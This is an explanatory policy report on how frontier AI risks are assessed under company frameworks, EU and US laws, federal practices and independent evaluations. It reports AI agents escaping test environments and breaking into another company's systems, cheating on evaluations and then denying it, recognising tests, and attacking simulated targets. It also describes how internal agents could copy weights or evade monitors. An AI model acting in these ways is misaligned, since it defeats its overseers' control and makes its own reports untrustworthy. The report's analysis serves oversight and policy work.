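Some companies exclude risks without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA only 10% for justifying its exclusions. In its framework, NVIDIA recognises the need to consider "speculative risks", but it leaves out loss of control and automated AI research without giving a reason. NVIDIA mainly sells chips and may judge that its own models are unlikely to pose these risks. If so, it could say this in a sentence, and outsiders could assess that judgement.

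Other critics object that the narrow scope omits harm that is already happening. Bengio and colleagues name unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent as prominent risks that frameworks emphasize less. Their own report also narrowed between 2025 and 2026, dropping bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They expect other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to examine the broader concerns.

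Deaths linked to chatbots show how the forum's four features can exclude a serious harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users died by suicide. If the claims are true, the chatbots added danger, there was a credible path to harm, and the result was irreversible. But the deaths happened one at a time, so they are unlike the sudden mass harm that the frameworks address. The state laws would not count them as a catastrophic risk either, even if the total passed 50.

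The AI Safety Index covers more of these harms because it includes major safety incidents, but the Future of Life Institute accepts that the index's coverage is incomplete. One of the index's reviewers called its measure "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute lists AI-related psychosis, damage to education, concentration of power and environmental costs among the harms that its benchmarks miss.

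Military use is the clearest example of a risk for which only one instrument in the table has a dedicated measure. The institute added this indicator in 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had gradually reversed their bans on military work. Reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use was within Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

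Without the indicator, a company could receive a good grade for preventing terrorists from using its model while reviewers ignored how an army used it. Even with the indicator, an outside grade cannot establish what happened in a military operation.

Adding every harm to every framework would not solve the problem, because a biosecurity team has no special knowledge of discrimination in hiring, and a long list could draw attention away from the worst dangers. Existing laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety may deal with many everyday harms better. But leaving a risk out of a framework is justified only if another institution examines it, so companies should name that institution when they exclude a risk.

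### Harms that build up across many models

Most of these instruments assess one model or one company at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from many models together. Suppose that each of ten models adds an independent 0.5% chance of a major disaster in a given year, and every company accepts up to 1% from its own model. All ten models pass, but the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

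Every company has stayed within its limit, but none is responsible for the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for a related problem, in which danger rises gradually when companies judge each model only by its marginal risk.

Gradual social change is even harder to attribute to one model. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe effects on employment and education that accumulate over time, and risks that grow as AI systems interact with one another and with organisations. For example, two companies' AI agents might behave acceptably in separate tests but cause harm when they negotiate with each other. A company that tests only its own agent could not predict this, and a regulator might struggle to decide whose model was at fault.

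The European Code comes closest to covering these harms, because it requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four they must always assess. That search could reveal dangers nobody has identified. Some companies already study how people use their models after release and consult experts outside the usual fields, but Stelling and colleagues found that no framework did well at looking for unknown risks. Even a company that searched carefully would mainly see how its own users behave, and might never notice a change that was small on each company's service but large across society.

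For harms that accumulate slowly, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment instead of a single test before release. Labour ministries, schools and health services could do much of this work because they can see effects across all the models people use. They would need data from AI companies to connect those effects to particular uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have little information about how companies monitor emerging risks or how well their safeguards work.

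## When in a model's life does each assessment apply?

Most legal duties on frontier AI companies apply when they release a model. By then, their own staff may have used it for weeks or months. The table shows what the main instruments require or invite at each stage, from training to an incident after release.

| Stage | Company frameworks | EU Code of Practice | Three state laws | US federal measures (all voluntary) |
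|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tests at points the company chooses | Notification and lighter tests | No test; registration in New York and Illinois from 2027 | Risk assessment before training starts |
| Internal deployment | Promises differ widely | Lighter tests at points the company chooses | Frameworks must cover it; regular summaries to the state | Risk assessment, monitoring and approval by senior leaders |
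| Weeks before release | Main tests against thresholds | Full assessment and Model Report | No separate duty | Government access for up to 30 days |
| Release | Decision on whether to proceed | Assessment must be complete | Public report | No separate step |
| Later updates | New tests if abilities may have grown | Full assessment before a significant update | New report for a substantially modified model | No separate step |
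| Incident | Response plans | First report within 2 to 15 days | First report within 15 days or 72 hours | Reports of incidents and near-misses |

The AI Safety Index has no column because it grades companies, not individual models. UK AISI has none because it can test a model at any stage the company agrees to.

### When the laws took effect

The EU's duties for the most advanced models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the delay was meant to give companies time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. The office also needed time to build the teams and procedures for enforcement. The European Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the office spent the year receiving information from companies and holding "technical compliance dialogues"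 with them. The office still prefers these talks, but it can use its new powers if the talks fail.

The duties were binding during that year. A company that released a covered model in October 2025 without assessing its risks would have broken the law, even though the AI Office could not yet enforce it. For models already on the EU market before August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

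California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Most provisions of Illinois's law take effect the same day as New York's, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Lawyers disagree about when Illinois will require public reports on new models. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028. But the final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies that date only to the framework and audit requirements. The confusion may arise because large developers' reports must summarise risk assessments carried out under their frameworks. In 2027 they could presumably use the frameworks that California and New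 York already require.

### From training to release

The EU's first deadline can fall while a model is still in training. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, or once the company knows that it will.

Companies that signed the Code of Practice must confirm their safety frameworks no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before putting the model on the EU market, whichever comes first. These deadlines appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text.

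During development, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of computing power or an increase in the number of people with access. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's full standards.

A company must complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market. The steps are much the same as in the companies' own frameworks, and if the company finds an unacceptable risk, it must add safeguards and start again. It can reuse earlier results that still apply. It then describes the risks and safeguards in a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive before the model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

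The American state laws have no equivalent testing schedule. From 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the earliest requirement in a model's life under these laws, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the model's dangers.

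All three states require developers to publish a report before or when they release a model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company can publish all this on release day, so outsiders may have no chance to find a weakness before the public starts using the model.

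The voluntary federal process can start earlier. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, as Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). If partners receive the model two weeks before the public, government testers could start about six weeks before the public release. But the order sets no minimum period of access.

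Giving a model to trusted partners may also make the state reports due earlier. The state laws count a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model (Illinois also exempts research). A bank that used the model to defend its own network would probably trigger the report, while one that only tested the model would not.

### Updates and incidents

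An update can make a released model more dangerous. Signatories to the European Code must repeat the full risk process before a significant update, as CSET explains. The states require a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company defines that term in its framework. Many small updates could therefore add up to a large change without a new report. Regular tests would help catch this, and the European Code lets companies schedule tests by date.

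Incident deadlines vary much more.

| Law | First report | Follow-up | In force since or from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; up to 15 days for other serious incidents | Updates every 4 weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | 2 August 2025 |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional amended report | 1 January 2026 |
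| New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional amended report | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional amended report | 1 January 2027 |

BCLP gives the two-day and five-day European deadlines, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the overall range and follow-up dates. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives California's 15-day deadline, and the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives New York's 72-hour deadline.

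New York and Illinois count the 72 hours from when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A short deadline therefore helps little if the company is slow to notice. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

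The definition of an incident can also delay or prevent a report. In New York and Illinois, the theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent could break out of a test and into another company's network without meeting any of these conditions. In Europe, the same break-in might require a report within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach.

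### A November 2026 release on the calendar

Suppose a large American developer that had signed the European Code released a model worldwide on 16 November 2026. The company learned on 1 June that the model would exceed the EU's computing threshold. Its staff started using the model on 5 October, and trusted partners in the United States received it on 2 November. The company sends California its summaries on internal use at the end of each calendar quarter.

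| Date | What was due or happened |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The Future of Life Institute stops collecting evidence for the AI Safety Index |
| 15 June | Last day to notify the European Commission |
| 13 July | Last day to confirm the European framework, if the company notified the Commission on 15 June |
| 30 September | Quarterly summary to California, before staff start using the model |
| 3 October | Earliest start of the federal 30-day window, if the model qualifies |
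| 5 October | Staff start using the model |
| 2 November | Partners receive the model; California's public report is due if they can use it for their own work |
| 16 November | Public release; the European assessment and Model Report must be complete, and California's public report is due if the company has not yet published it |
| 31 December | Next quarterly summary to California |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect |

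California would first receive a summary covering the model's internal use 87 days after that use began, which would be 45 days after the public release. New York and Illinois would require no public report on the original release, because their laws were not yet in force. They would require one if the company released a substantially modified version in 2027.

If the company discovered a serious cybersecurity breach on 20 November, its first European report would be due by 25 November. Its California report would be due by 5 December if the breach met the state's definition of a critical safety incident. If the company discovered a qualifying incident on 20 January 2027, New York and Illinois would require a report by 23 January.

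The company's published grade in the AI Safety Index would be based on evidence that was at least 166 days old on the day the new model was released. The grade could not reflect tests of that model or harm it had caused. It might still be a fair guide to things that change more slowly, such as the company's legal structure or whistleblowing policy.

Safety policies can change quickly too. Anthropic published version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. SaferAI's score is even older, since it is based on the May 2025 policy. The institute could make its grades more useful without regrading every company by printing the evidence date beside each grade and noting major changes between editions.

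### Why internal deployment is the hardest stage

A company's own staff may use a model before it has the safeguards planned for the public version. They may also give it far more access than a customer could. For example, an AI agent that helps with research might be able to change the company's code, start training runs or reach the computers that store the model weights. If it acts against its operators' intentions, it could copy its weights, run unmonitored or leave hidden code that lets it regain access later, and a filter on the public chatbot would not prevent any of this.

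Internal use can also speed up AI research. If a model substantially helps build its successor, the company may be close to having a more dangerous model before outsiders have assessed the first one. A test just before release would come too late to affect that work.

The state laws cover this stage only loosely. They require frameworks to cover models used "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California's summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to CalMatters. New York and Illinois exempt theirs from public-records requests. The laws don't require a company to send its findings before staff start using the model.

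The European Code covers models that companies use themselves as well as those they sell. But it requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market or when earlier results call for one. A company could make wide internal access a trigger point for lighter tests, and the AI Office could question its reasons if it did not.

The leading companies' own promises leave gaps at this stage too. OpenAI's framework calls for testing important agents that the company uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. However, a model at the framework's High threshold could need safeguards before release but not during internal use.

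Google's staff vetting makes sense for biological weapons but works less well for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model and background checks on users do not help. In September 2025 Google partly addressed this by extending its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only the use of a new model to improve later ones.

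### What the federal practices of October 2026 add

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies escaped their test environments. On 16 October, three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for managing such incidents. NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, developed the document. The Vanguard USA reports that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially non-public systems "with reduced safeguards". They therefore deal directly with the period before release.

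The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. An event can count even if nobody is hurt, so the definition is much broader than those in New York and Illinois. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

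According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices ask companies to take these steps:

1. Before a training run, test or deployment starts, assess the risks and get approval from senior leaders. One assessment can cover several runs.
2. Give agents only the access they need, and build ways to stop them quickly.
3. Monitor the model, its supporting software, the computers and the network, and keep the agents away from the monitoring systems and logs.
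4. After an incident, shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence.
5. Before restarting, check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
6. Notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, and voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA.

The practices also warn that a company that penalises a model during training for behaviour its monitors caught may teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The agencies therefore recommend recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

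The document's main advance is that it calls for an assessment before a training run starts, which the state laws do not require. But companies can ignore the practices, and the document sets no fixed deadline for voluntary reports. It recommends that companies share details with the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate.

In the TechRadar opinion piece, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the definition excludes agents that follow an attacker's malicious instructions. The agencies wanted to distinguish between hijacked agents and those that depart from their instructions. That distinction helps investigators find the cause, but matters less to a victim who needs a quick warning. The executive also complains that the document does not address outside organisations that agents have harmed. This is a fair criticism regarding those organisations' own preparations,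 although the practices do include a request for AI companies to notify them.

NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part may cover attacks on AI systems and another may cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agents might fail faster than people could react. For such failures, automatic shutdown would be more useful than even a 24-hour reporting deadline.

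### Testing before internal use

The main argument for testing a model before staff use it is that some harm could be hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a public chatbot, but it cannot recall stolen weights or easily find every change an agent made to the company's code. Early tests would also show which staff and systems should have access to the model.

Delay is the main objection. If a company leads its closest competitor by 90 days, a 14-day wait uses up about 16% of its lead. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would use up between two-thirds and all of it. A company that waits alone could lose its lead to a less careful one, so a rule for all companies would be fairer and easier to keep.

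Testing can be expensive, although running the model is not always the main cost. In UK AISI's Zero Energy hacking test, the best model's successful runs typically cost less than $200 each. Skilled people need much longer to design good tests, draw out a model's full abilities and interpret the results. A model also keeps changing during training, so a company that ran every test on every version would spend a lot on results that soon went out of date.

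Some early use is also necessary, because safety researchers have to work with a model to understand it. A complete ban on internal use before full testing would slow them down along with everyone else.

A better approach would be to match the tests to the level of access. After short automated tests, a small group could start using a model in a sealed environment. The company would then run fuller tests for hacking, sabotage and evasion of monitoring before it let agents change important code or work for long periods without supervision. Tests that matter mainly for public misuse, such as trials with novices, could wait until closer to release.

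The European Code already lets companies choose to test a model when they widen access to it, and the federal practices reduce the work by letting one assessment cover several runs. States could go further by requiring a summary before extensive internal use begins. Under this rule, if the staff's first use in the November example was extensive, California would have received the summary by 5 October instead of 31 December.

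## What evidence does each rest on, and how far can it be trusted?

Outside experts can check some kinds of evidence about a frontier model much more thoroughly than others. The table ranks five kinds from least to most checkable. Third-party assessors, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or check its practices.

| Evidence | What an outside expert can check | Who relies on it most |
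|---|---|---|
| Company statements, such as frameworks and survey answers | Whether they are clear and fit with other public information | Independent indices and the American state laws |
| System cards | The methods, if the company describes them, but rarely the results | Independent indices and the public |
| Tests through the public product | How a released model behaves with its safeguards on | Independent indices and university researchers |
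| Tests with special access | What a model can do without safeguards, often before release | Government institutes and third-party assessors |
| Work inside the company with its records | How the company trained, used and monitored the model | The company itself and, since 2026, a few third-party assessors |

At the top of the table, outsiders may not know whether a test took place. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, its system card mentioned no pre-release safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run tests and kept them private. A fuller system card can include findings from outside testers. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five of its own hacking evaluations alongside UK AISI's tests, so readers could compare them.

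Outside assessors can test released models without the company's help. The security start-up Gray Swan measures how often models get a high score without doing the task, a behaviour called reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Assessors with special access can also examine versions that the public never sees. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes testing GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, and comparing it with checkpoints, copies of a model that its developer saves during training.

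The ranking is different for the public, because any well-funded laboratory can repeat a test of a public chatbot but almost nobody can repeat an investigation inside OpenAI. When assessors see more of a company's records, the public depends less on the company's word but has to trust the assessors more.

UK AISI and CAISI get special access but cannot block a release. The state laws carry penalties, but they rely mostly on what companies write. The EU's AI Office could have both special access and the power to impose penalties.

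### What a dangerous-capability test can show

If a model breaks into a simulated network, the test shows that it can do so with the tools and time it had. If it fails, the reason may only be that the testers did not draw out its full ability. Neither result shows how likely anyone is to use the ability. OpenAI (2026) also stresses that tests with lowered safeguards do not show how the public product normally behaves.

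It is harder still to find out whether a model will misbehave when nobody asks it to. UK AISI calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what a model can do. One reason is that serious misbehaviour may be rare. OpenAI estimated that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Testers who ran 400 similar tasks would expect to see one case, but the chance of seeing none is:

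(1 − 0.00251)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a behaviour occurs about once in 400 tasks, evaluators would need to run about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. If it occurs once in a million tasks, they would need about three million. Finding no cases in a few hundred runs is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour won't occur in a model that does millions of tasks for its developer.

### An uplift trial with novices

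For biological weapons, the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials. The research organisation Active Site ran one between June and August 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one that could use the AI models of the time and one that had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

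Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group. But chance could explain these differences. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

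The result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which did not turn novices into competent virologists. However, only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. The estimated effect on a typical task ranges from a slight hindrance to substantial help. People with more training might also benefit more from the same models. The biggest limitation is the result's age, because a trial like this takes months and companies have since released much stronger models.

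### When a score is too low or too high

A model's score can be too low if testers don't draw out what it can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which may miss what models can do with tools and repeated attempts.

Cheating can have the opposite effect. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks to estimate its "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

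UK AISI ran 475 tests on each of five leading models and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the institute asked afterwards, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. Testers therefore need to examine what a model did during a test as well as its final score, which takes more time and access.

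A test also loses its value once every new model scores close to the maximum, because it cannot distinguish a model just above a danger threshold from one far above it. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run a campaign to influence people. The model scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and the targets were simulated people. Those are fair reasons for doubt, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by preparing harder tests before they need them.

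### Short access, selective disclosure and financial ties

Even good testers can run out of time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

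Outside investigators also had little time to examine the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

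Companies can also choose which results the public sees. In its 2025 answers to the AI Safety Index survey, OpenAI stated that outside testers needed its approval to publish pre-release results, and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Readers of these system cards therefore cannot tell whether the outside findings in them are typical.

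A similar problem arose between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices at its offices. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

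Financial ties are harder to weigh. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, but it also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it grades. There is no sign that this helped Nvidia, whose model was the easiest for attackers to manipulate in one set of Gray Swan's tests. Even an unpaid assessor has a reason to avoid upsetting a company if it depends on that company for access to its next model. Assessors could reduce suspicion by publishing their funding and the terms of their access.

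### Test awareness

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the institute's own tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

The figure means that the institute could seldom assume the model was acting as it would in ordinary use. But the model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the figure does not measure how much its behaviour changed.

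The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show how fast test awareness is growing. More worryingly, Mythos Preview's awareness was highest in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

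OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reasoned a lot about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the reverse of what people might expect, which is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The scores were therefore useful for comparing models but less useful for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

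Evaluators should also treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They studied why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on real people during UK AISI's tests in July. In repeated simulations, the model often decided that its targets were not real and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

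More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. But when a task involves tools, another model has to simulate their replies, and inconsistencies can reveal that the setting is artificial. Better models also notice signs that earlier ones missed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let developers monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

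### OpenAI's November 2026 agreements

Records of what a model did in training and in real work could avoid some of these problems, but only the company has those records. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. It linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

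| Assessor and subject | What it may see | What it may publish | What OpenAI still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour | Two reports with its own conclusions | Which staff it meets, and how much supporting evidence it publishes |
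| METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Checkpoints, records of the model's work and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information | The access and resources, which need its agreement |
| Transluce: the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which models, documents and researchers it can consult |
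| Goodfire: what happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with few public details | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Few terms are public |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control.
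2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Someone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If OpenAI removes evidence from a report, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. This improves on the summer's review of the monitoring system.

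Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are more tightly restricted. Apollo can suggest people to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. These terms come from Apollo's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

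METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI has acknowledged that this scope is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR proposed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also covers whether a company's agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

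Goodfire's independence is the least clear because much of its work, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work, will help OpenAI improve its models. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain separate, but it is awkward for an independent assessor to assess a company that recently considered buying it.

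### What access inside the company changes

Critics mainly object that OpenAI promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) carries the NPR report.

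The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Many employees could learn about a problem from a chance conversation or an old message, but an assessor who sees only agreed records may not know what to ask for. Some restrictions are still reasonable, because an assessor who works with several companies could carry secrets from one to another. But because assessors work under confidentiality terms, OpenAI could let them choose whom to interview and still protect its secrets.

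Even so, the agreements give outsiders evidence that a pre-release test cannot. Apollo's third claim concerns what models did in OpenAI's own work, where there was less to indicate a test. METR can look for misbehaviour at different points in training, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Both can also reveal dangers before a model reaches the public. This evidence still depends on OpenAI's records, which may omit what its monitoring systems failed to capture.

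The assessments are also short. Transluce initially has six weeks, and a model or a monitoring system can change soon after an assessor leaves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way for assessors to raise urgent concerns. It also recommends giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar work. Continuous access would cost more and need more qualified assessors, but it would let assessors check whether a company's fixes worked.

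Mowshowitz points out a more basic gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest with a second assessment, which it and OpenAI plan for early 2027. That assessment would last about eight weeks and partly cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

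## Who answers when an assessment is wrong or ignored?

Executives ultimately decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Safety staff advise them and boards oversee them, but few people outside the company can overrule them before release. Regulators in Europe and some American states can penalize companies afterwards. For a large company, the maximum European fine is more than a thousand times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

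### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on what each new frontier model can do. If the model has reached a capability threshold, the group also reviews a report on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left that committee in 2024, which made it somewhat more independent of the management it supervises.

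At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy, decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. They do so after internal experts have drafted a Risk Report and colleagues have looked for weaknesses in it. They also approve the report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism only afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models.

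Anthropic's chief executive therefore needs one other person's agreement, while OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic's officer is an employee and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer also interprets the policy, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic reduces this conflict of interest by letting staff report to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

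At Google, an internal governance body decides. At all three companies, the decision-makers work for the company that will profit from the release.

Companies can also fall behind their own plans without breaking a rule. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold for hacking, and the company was still applying its existing framework. It had responded to the danger two weeks earlier by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, and had said that a new version of the framework was in preparation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But nobody could hold OpenAI to the earlier update, because the company had described it only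 as an expectation.

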